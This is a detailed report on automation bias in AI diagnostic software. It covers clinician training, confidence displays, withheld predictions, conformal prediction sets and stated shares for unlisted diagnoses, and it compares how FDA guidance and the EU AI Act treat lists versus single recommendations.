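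These students also had a much easier task than doctors. They had practised diagnosing the seven possible faults by hand and passed a test on it, and the readings were always enough to identify the fault. A GP who doubts a list often can't find out during the consultation whether it is right, and may not know of the disease it omits. So the Berlin results probably show the most that practice with failures could achieve, at least when the doctor lacks the knowledge to reach the right diagnosis alone.

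Dratsch's team gave radiologists the opposite experience in the mammogram experiment. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists first saw ten mammograms with correct AI ratings, to establish the AI's credibility before the wrong ratings appeared. Moderately experienced radiologists rated 81.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI was right and 24.8% when it was wrong. The ten correct ratings may have made them less careful, but the experiment can't confirm this because it had no group that saw an early mistake. In Berlin, students were no more likely to accept the final wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five.

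Manzey and Raja Parasuraman were more pessimistic in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review whose abstract states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey's own experiments suggest that this is true only in the strict sense that training does not prevent every error. Practice with failures seems to have prevented many errors of the kind that students had practised avoiding.

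### Training that doesn't create distrust

Training doctors on cases where the AI is wrong could also make them reject more of its correct suggestions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites some in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing about as well as they should have expected.

When a model is usually right, even a small loss of trust can cancel the benefit of training. Suppose a course had helped the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues keep 80% of their correct answers when the model was wrong, instead of 65%. They would have gained about seven correct answers. But if the course had also led them to adopt 60% of the model's corrections instead of 64%, they would have lost about as many, because the model was right far more often than it was wrong.

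A trial of training therefore needs to include both correct and wrong suggestions, and to count separately how often doctors reject the correct ones and accept the wrong ones. Half the vignettes in Qazi's flawed-advice group contained planted errors. That proportion is useful for measuring vulnerability to bad advice, but doctors who practised on it would learn to expect far more mistakes than a good model makes. The safest practice set is probably a random sample of the tool's real output, plus some extra failures that the trainer identifies as added.

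Some software already gives clinicians feedback as they work, but only on their own mistakes, not the software's. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a program that checks the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment in a patient's record and shows a red alert for serious problems. Over time, clinicians who could see the alerts had fewer visits that the program first rated red. The researchers conclude that these clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the program pointed them out.

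That is encouraging evidence that frequent, immediate feedback changes how clinicians work. However, the evidence of improvement came from the program's own assessments, so some clinicians may have learned to write records that passed its checks. Clinicians' severity ratings did correspond to the program's, but two human raters agreed only weakly about which visits contained errors (0.22 to 0.29 across the four categories). Such alerts also can't teach clinicians to recognize when the program is wrong, and if it regularly misses a disease, they may learn to miss it too.

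Medical schools have begun to combine general instruction with practice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a built-in AI chatbot. For residents, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* recommends DEFT-AI, a form of supervision in which trainees explain their reasoning before they look at the AI's recommendation. The supervisor can then see what the AI changed and discuss with the trainee whether the change was justified. This discussion is probably the valuable part, because Chanda's physicians also answered before seeing the AI's suggestions and still gave up some correct answers.

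Sakamoto's exercise would give doctors practice with feedback on a particular tool if it revealed the answer after every case. A hospital could take past patients whose final diagnosis it knows, show doctors the list its software produced for each one, and ask whether they think it includes the correct diagnosis. Doctors who wrongly accepted two-thirds of the incomplete lists would find that out within an hour, and could see which kinds of disease the software tends to leave out. They would have to repeat the exercise whenever the hospital changed the model, since a new one is likely to miss different diseases.

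## Confidence ratings, withheld advice and a stated share for unlisted diagnoses

Unlike training, a change to the screen reaches everyone who uses the software. Researchers have tested two such changes with clinicians: showing how reliable each piece of advice is, and hiding advice that is likely to be wrong. A third option is to tell doctors how often the correct diagnosis is missing from lists like the one they are reading. This has a sound statistical basis, but apparently nobody has tested it with doctors.

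### A traffic light beside the advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a numeric rating and a red, orange or green light.

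Physicians given the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same group's 2025 trial, planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. The ratings may therefore prevent much of that harm, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

According to the trial's registration, the rating was the average confidence of three models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% average 75%, so one low rating can turn the light red. An average of 78% also gives a red light, although about 78% of the advice with that rating would be correct if the ratings were well calibrated. A doctor who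 rejected everything marked red would therefore lose a lot of correct advice.

The researchers did not test the parts separately. The benchmark figure probably contributed least, because it was the same for every vignette and so couldn't help anyone tell good advice from bad. It may also have been misleading, since half of the recommendations contained errors.

The planted errors probably also made the rating more accurate than it would be in a clinic, because GPT-5.1 was rating advice that it would not have given. In ordinary use, the mistakes would be the model's own, and other models trained on similar text might make them too. All three could then assign high confidence to the same wrong diagnosis. So although the trial is good evidence that physicians can use an accurate warning, it is weak evidence that three language models can provide one.

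The main score also averages all six vignettes. If the whole gain came from the three with flawed advice, scores on those rose by about 15 points. But a 20-point gain on those three and a 5-point loss on the three with correct advice would produce almost the same average, and that loss would matter much more in a clinic, where most of the advice is correct.

### Why word probabilities are not disease probabilities

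An ordinary image classifier calculates a probability for each disease it was trained to recognise, whereas a language model calculates probabilities for the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) state the problem, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability", in the subtitle of their paper *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*.

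Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The most likely diagnosis is". It might give 30% to "pulmonary", 15% to "PE" and 10% to "acute". None of these figures is the probability of pulmonary embolism, because all three words could begin that diagnosis and "pulmonary" could also begin "pulmonary oedema". Adding up the probabilities of every possible wording of pulmonary embolism would give the probability that the model names it at that point in the text. That could differ from how often similar patients have an embolism, for example because unusual diseases are overrepresented in published case reports.

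Researchers can avoid the wording problem by choosing the candidate diagnoses themselves. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes one method, which combines the probabilities of all the words in each candidate's name and rescales the results to total 100%. If the model gives "coronary disease" 4%, "acid reflux" 2% and "pulmonary embolism" 2%, the rescaled figures are 50%, 25% and 25%. The rescaling removes the other 92%, which covered every other way of continuing the sentence, including the names of other diseases.

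A simpler method is to ask the model for a percentage, but the model generates that number as text too, so it need not match a real frequency. Gao and colleagues tested both word probabilities and stated percentages on the records of 660 American hospital patients. They asked two older models, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, about sepsis, abnormal heart rhythm and heart failure. The word probabilities for "yes" stayed between 32.3% and 33.7%, whatever the patient's condition. On average, neither method was better than chance at ranking patients with a disease above patients without it.

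Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, can hide a failure like this. It groups a model's answers by their stated probability, finds the gap between that probability and the actual frequency in each group, and averages the gaps. Mistral's word probabilities had errors of 0.07 for sepsis (which affected 43% of the patients), 0.18 for abnormal rhythm (16%) and 0.21 for heart failure (11%). These errors mostly reflect how far each disease's frequency was from 33%. A program that gave every patient a 43% chance of sepsis would have had almost no calibration error but been useless for deciding which patients to treat.

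### How reliable current models' percentages are

Newer models do much better, but doctors still can't take their percentages at face value. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) compared the percentages in answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with those from Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly. Both were overconfident on every set of questions, GPT-6 Sol by 8.4 to 16.0 points and Jev by 5.8 to 13.6. On one set, MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol was right only 41.1% of the time when it gave a probability between 80% and 90%.

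High percentages seem more trustworthy. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol was right every time it stated a probability of 90% or more. It stated probabilities that high for nearly all of the examination questions but only 44% of the diagnostic vignettes. This is compatible with the first study, in which GPT-6 Sol was most overconfident below 90%. Together, the studies suggest that a stated 95% from this model can be very informative while 85% may not be, although a doctor would naturally read the two figures as nearly the same.

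The best-calibrated model can be less useful than another. On the rheumatology vignettes, Clef had the lowest calibration error but was rarely confident enough to reach the threshold for accepting an answer. Jev's percentages were better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol's on MetaMedQA, but they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on a set of diagnostic questions. A hospital would therefore need to check a model's percentages on its own kind of cases, and again whenever it changed the model.

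A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on one type of case. The model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was slightly underconfident overall. In most test conditions it was right every time, with an average confidence of 75% to 85%. But when signs of moderate Alzheimer-type disease conflicted with signs of depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, and its average confidence was still 73%. Nine trials are too few for a reliable rate, but a doctor might want a second opinion in this sort of ambiguous case.

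Some developers choose not to display percentages. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic program for clinics with few resources that has a calibration error of 0.275 and is least well calibrated for the most critical conditions. The program ranks the diagnoses and shows a severity label and a bar for each. This avoids the false precision of a number, but each bar's length is proportional to the same unreliable estimate, so readers may still conclude that a bar twice as long means a disease twice as likely.

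### Hiding advice that is wrong

Software that can tell when its advice is unreliable could hide that advice instead of rating it, an approach researchers call selective prediction. They have often assumed that doctors who don't see the advice will decide as they would have without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 American clinicians, mostly physicians, who treat hospital patients.

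The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or any combination of the three. For each patient, clinicians rated the likelihood of each disease from 0 to 100 and chose treatments. They judged three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI, a model trained on X-rays and medical records, scored each disease separately.

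The AI made 135 predictions across 45 patients. Jabbour and colleagues picked out 28 on which it was right only 10% of the time. One group of clinicians saw these predictions along with the rest, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place. The table covers only these 28 predictions.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Wrong prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis correct | 63% | 53% | 62% |
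| Diagnosed a disease the patient did not have | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed a disease the patient had | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment decision correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave an unnecessary treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed a necessary treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the AI's wrong predictions restored almost all of the lost diagnostic accuracy, but clinicians missed more diseases and wrongly diagnosed fewer than they did without AI. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%, was significant.

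Clinicians missed a disease seven points more often when it was present and diagnosed it seven points less often when it was absent. This suggests that they were about as good as before at telling patients who had the disease from those who didn't, but had become more reluctant to diagnose a disease when the AI gave it no score. The treatment figures don't fit this explanation as well, because missed treatments rose by 11 points while unnecessary ones hardly changed.

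Clinicians may have taken the AI's deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, even though each had to answer correctly before starting that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the diseases with scores came to mind more easily, which resembles the attention explanation for unpacking. A high score for heart failure may also have seemed to explain the patient's breathlessness, so clinicians saw less need for a second cause.

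The same clinicians always judged the patients without AI first, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the difference from the no-AI column. The comparison between showing and withholding the predictions is more reliable, because the researchers assigned clinicians to those two groups at random. When the AI deferred, the share of treatments missed rose from 35% without AI to 37% among clinicians who had used decision support software before, and from 30% to 43% among those who had not. The researchers did not test the difference between experienced and new users for significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

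Withholding the bad predictions did not reduce the benefit of the good ones. On the other 107, where the AI was right 91% of the time, diagnostic accuracy rose from 80% without AI to 86% in both groups. Weighting the two sets by size gives overall accuracy of about 76% without AI, 79% with every prediction shown and 81% with the bad ones withheld.

That 81% is probably the best a hospital could get from this model, because Jabbour and colleagues used the right answers to decide which predictions to hide. A program in clinical use would have to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, so it would hide some correct predictions and show some wrong ones.

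Withholding is also riskier with a list of diagnoses, because a program that silently drops a doubtful disease may leave the list incomplete. Clinicians in Jabbour's study tended to miss a disease even though the screen listed it for them to rate, and a doctor reading a shortened list wouldn't have that reminder.

### What share belongs to unlisted diagnoses

A line reading "not on this list: 20%" would show clinicians a probability for unlisted diagnoses. AI percentages often omit this. For example, the benchmark in *DDX-TRACE* (2026) scales the probabilities of four diagnoses to total 100%, leaving none for any other diagnosis.

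A hospital could estimate the missing share from its own records by running the software on first-visit notes from past patients whose final diagnosis is known, then counting how many lists included that diagnosis. If 80% did, an average of 20% belongs to the residual category for similar patients. The percentages for the listed diseases have to shrink so that the total stays at 100%. The figures for the man with chest pain might be as follows.

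| | Percentages from the software | With 20% for unlisted diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease | 50% | 40% |
| Chest wall syndrome | 30% | 24% |
| Acid reflux | 20% | 16% |
| Not on this list | | 20% |

The first column implies that the man can't have a pulmonary embolism. In the second, pulmonary embolism and all other unlisted diseases have a combined probability of 20%. The listed diseases keep the same proportions to one another, which is right only if the software's percentages are accurate whenever its list is complete.

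The 20% is an average and may suit few individual patients. Suppose the hospital sees equal numbers of patients with routine and unusual problems, and lists are complete for 95% of the routine patients and 65% of the unusual ones. The overall figure is 80%, but the residual category should get 5% for routine patients and 35% for unusual ones. Stating 20% for everyone would cause needless worry about the routine patients and too little about the unusual ones. The hospital could calculate a separate figure for each type of complaint, but each would rest on fewer patients. Even with 200 patients, an estimate of 80% has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points.

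Doctors should also treat the figure as a starting point. Suppose the man has a swollen calf, and this finding is five times as common in patients whose disease is missing from the list as in those whose disease is on it. The probability that his disease is missing then rises from 20% to 56% (odds of 0.25 × 5 = 1.25). The line would be most useful if it prompted doctors to look for unexplained findings, as Sakamoto's team recommends.

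### Choosing the error rate first

A hospital could decide how often it will accept an incomplete list and let the length vary, instead of measuring how often a list is incomplete. In conformal prediction, a method for doing this, the user chooses an error rate, α, and the program produces a set of diagnoses that contains the correct one with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose α is 20%, and the hospital has 99 past patients with known diagnoses, called the calibration set. The procedure has four steps:

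1. For each past patient, find the probability the software gave to the correct diagnosis and subtract it from 1. If it gave the correct diagnosis 90%, the score is 0.10.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the number of patients plus one by 1 − α, rounding up if necessary. Here, 100 × 0.80 is 80, so the 80th score becomes the threshold.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

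If the 80th score is 0.88, the program lists every diagnosis to which it gives at least 12%. Suppose it gives the man with chest pain 45% for coronary disease, 28% for chest wall syndrome, 14% for reflux, 7% for pneumonia and 6% for pulmonary embolism. His list contains the first three. If it gives a patient with an obvious case of shingles 95% for that diagnosis, the list contains only shingles. The doctor can therefore take a longer list as a sign that the software is less certain.

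The guarantee comes from how the scores rank. If the new patient is drawn from the same population as the 99 earlier ones, the score of the new patient's correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has an 80 in 100 chance of being among the lowest 80, in which case the diagnosis is on the list. The guarantee still holds if the software's percentages are badly calibrated, but the lists get longer.

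The 80% applies to patients as a group, not to the man with chest pain individually. Lists could be complete for 95% of routine patients and 65% of unusual ones and still satisfy the guarantee. The 80% is also an average over the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With 99 calibration patients, the true share of complete lists will usually be between 72% and 87%, and the hospital won't know where in that range it falls. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee could give clinics an unjustified sense of safety, because they are unlikely to collect new calibration sets often.

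The standard method also treats all omissions as equally bad. The man's 6% chance of a pulmonary embolism may well justify a test, but embolism is not on his list because the cut-off is 12%. Lowering α would add it, along with other diseases that may be no more likely and much less dangerous.

The method is also harder to apply to language models, because it needs a score for every disease a patient might have, and a model that lists five diagnoses gives no score to the rest. Llama 3.1 left the final diagnosis off 30% of its lists for difficult cases, so no cut-off could make 80% of those lists include it. The model would have to write longer lists or score a fixed set of diseases.

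### What people do with these lists

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) recruited 450 members of the public for three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for a fifth of a second, identifying emotions in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Participants had no help, saw the software's top three answers, or saw a conformal set that was as likely as the top three to contain the right answer. All participants could choose any answer, including ones the software hadn't listed.

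People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with three fixed answers in all three tasks. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three fixed answers. The improvement was greatest when the conformal set contained a single answer, and these sets were also shorter on average. The benefit may therefore have come as much from having fewer wrong answers to consider as from seeing how uncertain the software was. On two of the three tasks, the software's first choice alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help.

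The participants' willingness to choose answers outside the set is more relevant to unlisted diagnoses. Everyone who saw a set also saw how often such sets contained the right answer.

| | Sets that contain the right answer, as stated to participants | Answers chosen from the three fixed options | Answers chosen from the conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
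| Names | 98% | 99% | 99% |

People shown conformal sets chose an answer outside the set about as often as they should have. This looks much better than the result of the fault tree experiments, where students left far too little probability for the missing branches. But the stated percentage may not explain the difference, because Cresswell and colleagues had no group that saw a set without it. The right answer was also visible on the screen even when it was outside the set, and people may have chosen outside answers in the wrong cases.

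In another experiment, people were less accurate when they could choose an answer outside the conformal set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected about 194,000 answers from 2,751 members of the public, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants had to choose from the set in the strict version, while the lenient version also let them click "Other" and pick a category outside it. Accuracy was higher in the strict version across the whole range of useful error rates.

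Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by comparing two counts from the lenient version. People found the right answer outside an incomplete set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set was complete. The second count may include people who picked a wrong category from the set, which could also happen in the strict version, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm the "Other" button did. The software was also more accurate than the participants (84.8% against 76.0%), so overruling it tends to lower accuracy.

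A strict version would be unacceptable in medicine, because a doctor whose patient had an unlisted disease could never diagnose it. Doctors can also examine the patient and order tests, whereas the participants had only the photograph the software had already classified. The experiment is still a reason to think that a "not on this list" line may draw doctors away from correct diagnoses that are on the list.

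### No test with clinicians so far

Medical research on conformal prediction has mostly measured the prediction sets, not how doctors use them. Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, found 14 papers on clinical applications, most of them written without input from practising clinicians. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that it is unclear how a person should ideally use a set, since a set doesn't show how likely each of its members is.

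Recent tests on medical images show why doctors' reactions to conformal sets matter. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the set contained the right answer in 79.7% of cases where the model's first choice was wrong. One breast cancer patient's set had three entries that differed on HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, so a doctor would know to order another test. But in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the sets often included categories that experts considered unlikely. LeBlanc's experiments suggest that unlikely alternatives barely reduce confidence in a leading diagnosis.

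No published experiment appears to have given clinicians an AI list with a "not on this list" line, with or without a percentage. The Stanford doctors in Redelmeier's study estimated a probability for "none of the above", but the study involved no software and nobody told them what the figure should be. Sakamoto's physicians, who accepted most of the incomplete AI lists as complete, also had no figure for how often to expect a list to be incomplete.

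A trial could show doctors the same lists with no extra line, with the words "not on this list", or with those words and a measured percentage. Some lists would need to be incomplete, and doctors would state a probability for each listed disease and for all others combined, before and after reading. The fault tree results suggest that the words alone would have only a modest effect. A percentage might have a larger one, partly because doctors' estimates move towards any number they have just considered. The trial should also count the tests doctors order, because a doctor who sees "20%" beside every list may start investigating patients with only a strained muscle.

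## How US and EU rules treat lists and single recommendations

In the United States, a program that gives doctors a list of possible diagnoses can be exempt from regulation as a medical device, while a program that gives a single diagnosis traditionally could not be. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) justified this distinction partly by automation bias, assuming that doctors over-rely on a single answer more than on a list. It relaxed the distinction in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act also mentions automation bias but treats lists and single answers alike.

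### Four criteria in US law

Congress set the American rule in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. Software that supports a clinician's decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
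2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A program for the man with chest pain could use his symptoms, his blood pressure and a doctor's written report of his electrocardiogram, but not the trace itself. A commercial version of the system in Spitzer's experiment would be a device in all three of its formats because it would read CT and MRI images.

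The third criterion doesn't mention lists, but in its 2022 guidance the FDA interpreted "recommendations" to exclude a specific diagnostic output. A ranked list of options met the criterion, but a single diagnosis or a probability or risk score for a specific disease did not. The agency argued that automation bias was more likely with a single output than with a list, and more likely in urgent situations, when users have less time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore failed the third criterion too.

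The law firm Sidley (2022) objected that Congress can't have meant automation bias to disqualify software, because all decision support involves automation. It also argued that adding unlikely options to a list could do more harm than good when one diagnosis is by far the most likely. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought some of the FDA's conditions had no basis in the statute.

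Sidley's second objection has some experimental support. LeBlanc found that irrelevant alternatives reduced people's confidence in a leading answer much less than plausible ones did. A company could have turned a single diagnosis into a list by adding four far-fetched ones, and so met the third criterion without giving doctors much reason to reconsider.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA published new guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls that unusual for changes of this size. The FDA published a corrected version of the guidance on 29 January.

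Software that gives a specific diagnostic output still fails the third criterion. But the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One of its examples is a program that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The program may show several diagnoses, or just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

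The agency also dropped its statement that a single output is more likely than a list to cause automation bias. It kept the point about urgency but moved it to the fourth criterion, reasoning that a hurried clinician can't review the basis for a recommendation. The agency cites a 2004 aerospace conference paper to support this. Rosbach's experiment is more relevant, because the AI's estimates influenced pathologists more when they were short of time.

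The table shows how both versions apply to three displays, assuming the software uses only the patient's history, vital signs and laboratory results, the decision isn't urgent, and the doctor can review the basis for the output.

| Display | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | Not a device | Not a device |
| The same list with percentages | Probably a device | Unclear, but enforcement seems unlikely |
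| A single diagnosis | A device | Still a device, but no enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate |

The second row is uncertain because the FDA's 2026 guidance has no example of a list with percentages. The percentages could count as a more exact ranking of the options, which the FDA allows, or as five separate predictions of disease. The agency now tolerates some predictions, including a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, but that example doesn't concern a disease the patient may already have. A cautious company might leave the percentages out for this reason alone, even if they were accurate.

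The FDA still distinguishes lists from single answers in its examples of software regulated as devices. A program that ranks possible diagnoses from an image fails the first two criteria but meets the third. A program that decides whether a skin lesion is malignant fails all three, the third because it gives a single answer.

The urgency of a decision can matter more than whether software gives a list or a single recommendation. Software that ranks possible diagnoses for a man whose chest has hurt during exercise for several weeks may fall outside device regulation. The same software sold for emergency departments, where the doctor must quickly decide whether such a man is having a heart attack, doesn't meet the fourth criterion, however many diagnoses it lists.

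### When one diagnosis is enough

The guidance doesn't specify how improbable the alternatives must be before software can show only one diagnosis. Suppose a program gives coronary disease a 90% probability and five other diseases 2% each. Each alternative might seem highly improbable, but together they account for one patient in ten. One of them could be pulmonary embolism, which may justify a test even at a 2% probability.

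The software would usually have to make this judgment itself for each patient, and a model as overconfident as GPT-6 Sol was on MetaMedQA will often get it wrong. If a program hid the alternatives whenever such a model's stated probability passed 80%, it would often hide them when the doctor most needed them. The FDA could reduce this risk by asking companies to show how often the diagnosis is correct when their software displays only one.

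Under enforcement discretion, software that gives a single diagnosis is still legally a device, and the FDA can resume enforcement by changing its guidance. Software that gives a list and meets all four criteria is exempt from device regulation by statute. Companies therefore still have a legal reason to prefer lists, though a weaker one than before.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an independent body to assess the device before sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information for diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, which requires such an assessment. Software sold for differential diagnosis will therefore normally be high-risk, whether it displays five diagnoses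 or one. A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't a medical device if its developer doesn't intend it for diagnosis, even if doctors use it that way.

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation
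- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely

The article describes automation bias as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. It specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which include all three displays in the table. Article 26 requires a hospital that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

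Knowing about automation bias doesn't reliably prevent it. The physicians in Qazi's study had taken a course on AI but still did much worse with flawed advice, and a warning alone protected the Berlin engineering students far less than practice with failures did. A company that met this duty with an on-screen notice would probably protect patients less than one that let doctors practise on the software's real mistakes. Article 14 doesn't specify either method.

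Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not yet bind the makers of diagnostic software. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies the article's duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 14 would not apply to them directly.

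### Does a list leave the doctor freer?

The FDA originally distinguished lists from single recommendations on the assumption that a list leaves more of the decision to the doctor. If the software shows only coronary disease, the doctor has to think of alternatives such as reflux and pulmonary embolism unaided. When all three are listed, the doctor can look for findings that distinguish them. Redelmeier's experiments support this assumption, because naming plausible alternatives reduced the probability that doctors gave to the diagnoses they were already considering.

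Khanna's trial compares lists and single recommendations most directly. Without explanations, wrong advice did less damage when the AI named two options with percentages than when it named one. But the second option was sometimes correct, so this doesn't show that the longer advice made students think more independently.

The argument against the assumption is that doctors can accept the first entry on a ranked list as easily as a single answer. Radiologists in Spitzer's study matched the model's wrong first diagnosis more often when it gave a list than when it gave a single answer, although the model made different mistakes in the two formats. Sakamoto's study of physicians showed that a list can also look complete when it isn't. A single diagnosis is obviously not a full differential, so it may leave a doctor more aware that other possibilities exist, though no experiment has tested this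 directly.

The fourth criterion doesn't fully solve this problem, because it concerns the basis for the recommendations the software presents. A doctor can check why a program suggested reflux, but if pulmonary embolism is missing, there is no recommendation to check, and the doctor may not learn whether the program evaluated it and rated it unlikely or never evaluated it. The FDA recommends telling users about missing or unexpected patient data, which could reveal that nobody had entered the man's swollen calf, but a program can also omit a disease when the patient data are complete.

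Under the FDA's guidance, a list of follow-up options after a mammogram is a device when, among other failings, it doesn't show the clinician which variables most influenced it. A language model can always write reasons for its list, but they may not be what led it to those diagnoses. The FDA doesn't explain whether such reasons count as the basis for a recommendation. If they do, a model could meet the fourth criterion more easily by writing persuasively, yet explanations made wrong advice more persuasive to the students in Khanna's study.

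A doctor's freedom probably depends less on the number of diagnoses than on whether the alternatives are plausible, how strongly the display favours the first diagnosis and whether the doctor has time to investigate. The FDA seems to be moving towards this view for generative AI. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that, in an August 2026 discussion paper, the agency said "directiveness" may be a matter of degree. An output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personalised, even without words such as "recommend". By that standard, five diagnoses with "Best Fit" beside the first are closer to a single recommendation than five equally prominent ones.

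### How often the list is wrong

Neither rule requires software to display how often its lists omit the correct diagnosis, or to include a line for unlisted diseases. This is odd in the US guidance, because the FDA's definition of automation bias includes "failing to act because of not being prompted to do so". The agency calls this an error of omission, using the term to cover more than the failure to adopt a correct suggestion. A doctor makes this error by overlooking a pulmonary embolism because it wasn't on the list.

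US and EU rules both address how companies report accuracy, but neither specifically calls for them to say how often a list includes the correct diagnosis. The FDA recommends that companies describe the results of their validation studies so that clinicians can judge how well the software might work for their patients. The AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and the measures used, but it doesn't prescribe a measure for lists of diagnoses. A company could report only that its first diagnosis is correct 60% of the time. For the other 40% of patients, the correct diagnosis might be lower on the list in nearly all cases or in hardly any. Even a company that did report how often its lists include the correct diagnosis could put that figure in a manual that doctors never open while reading a list.

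The FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, goes further by proposing tests for generative AI. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, these tests would examine whether a differential is complete, whether the software settles on a diagnosis too early and whether it shows false confidence. They would also cover automation bias. The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026. The paper sets no requirements, and formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

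The proposed tests would also apply only to medical devices, and the paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices. A program that ranks diagnoses from a patient's history could remain outside device regulation because it shows a list. Its maker would then not have to measure how often that list is incomplete.
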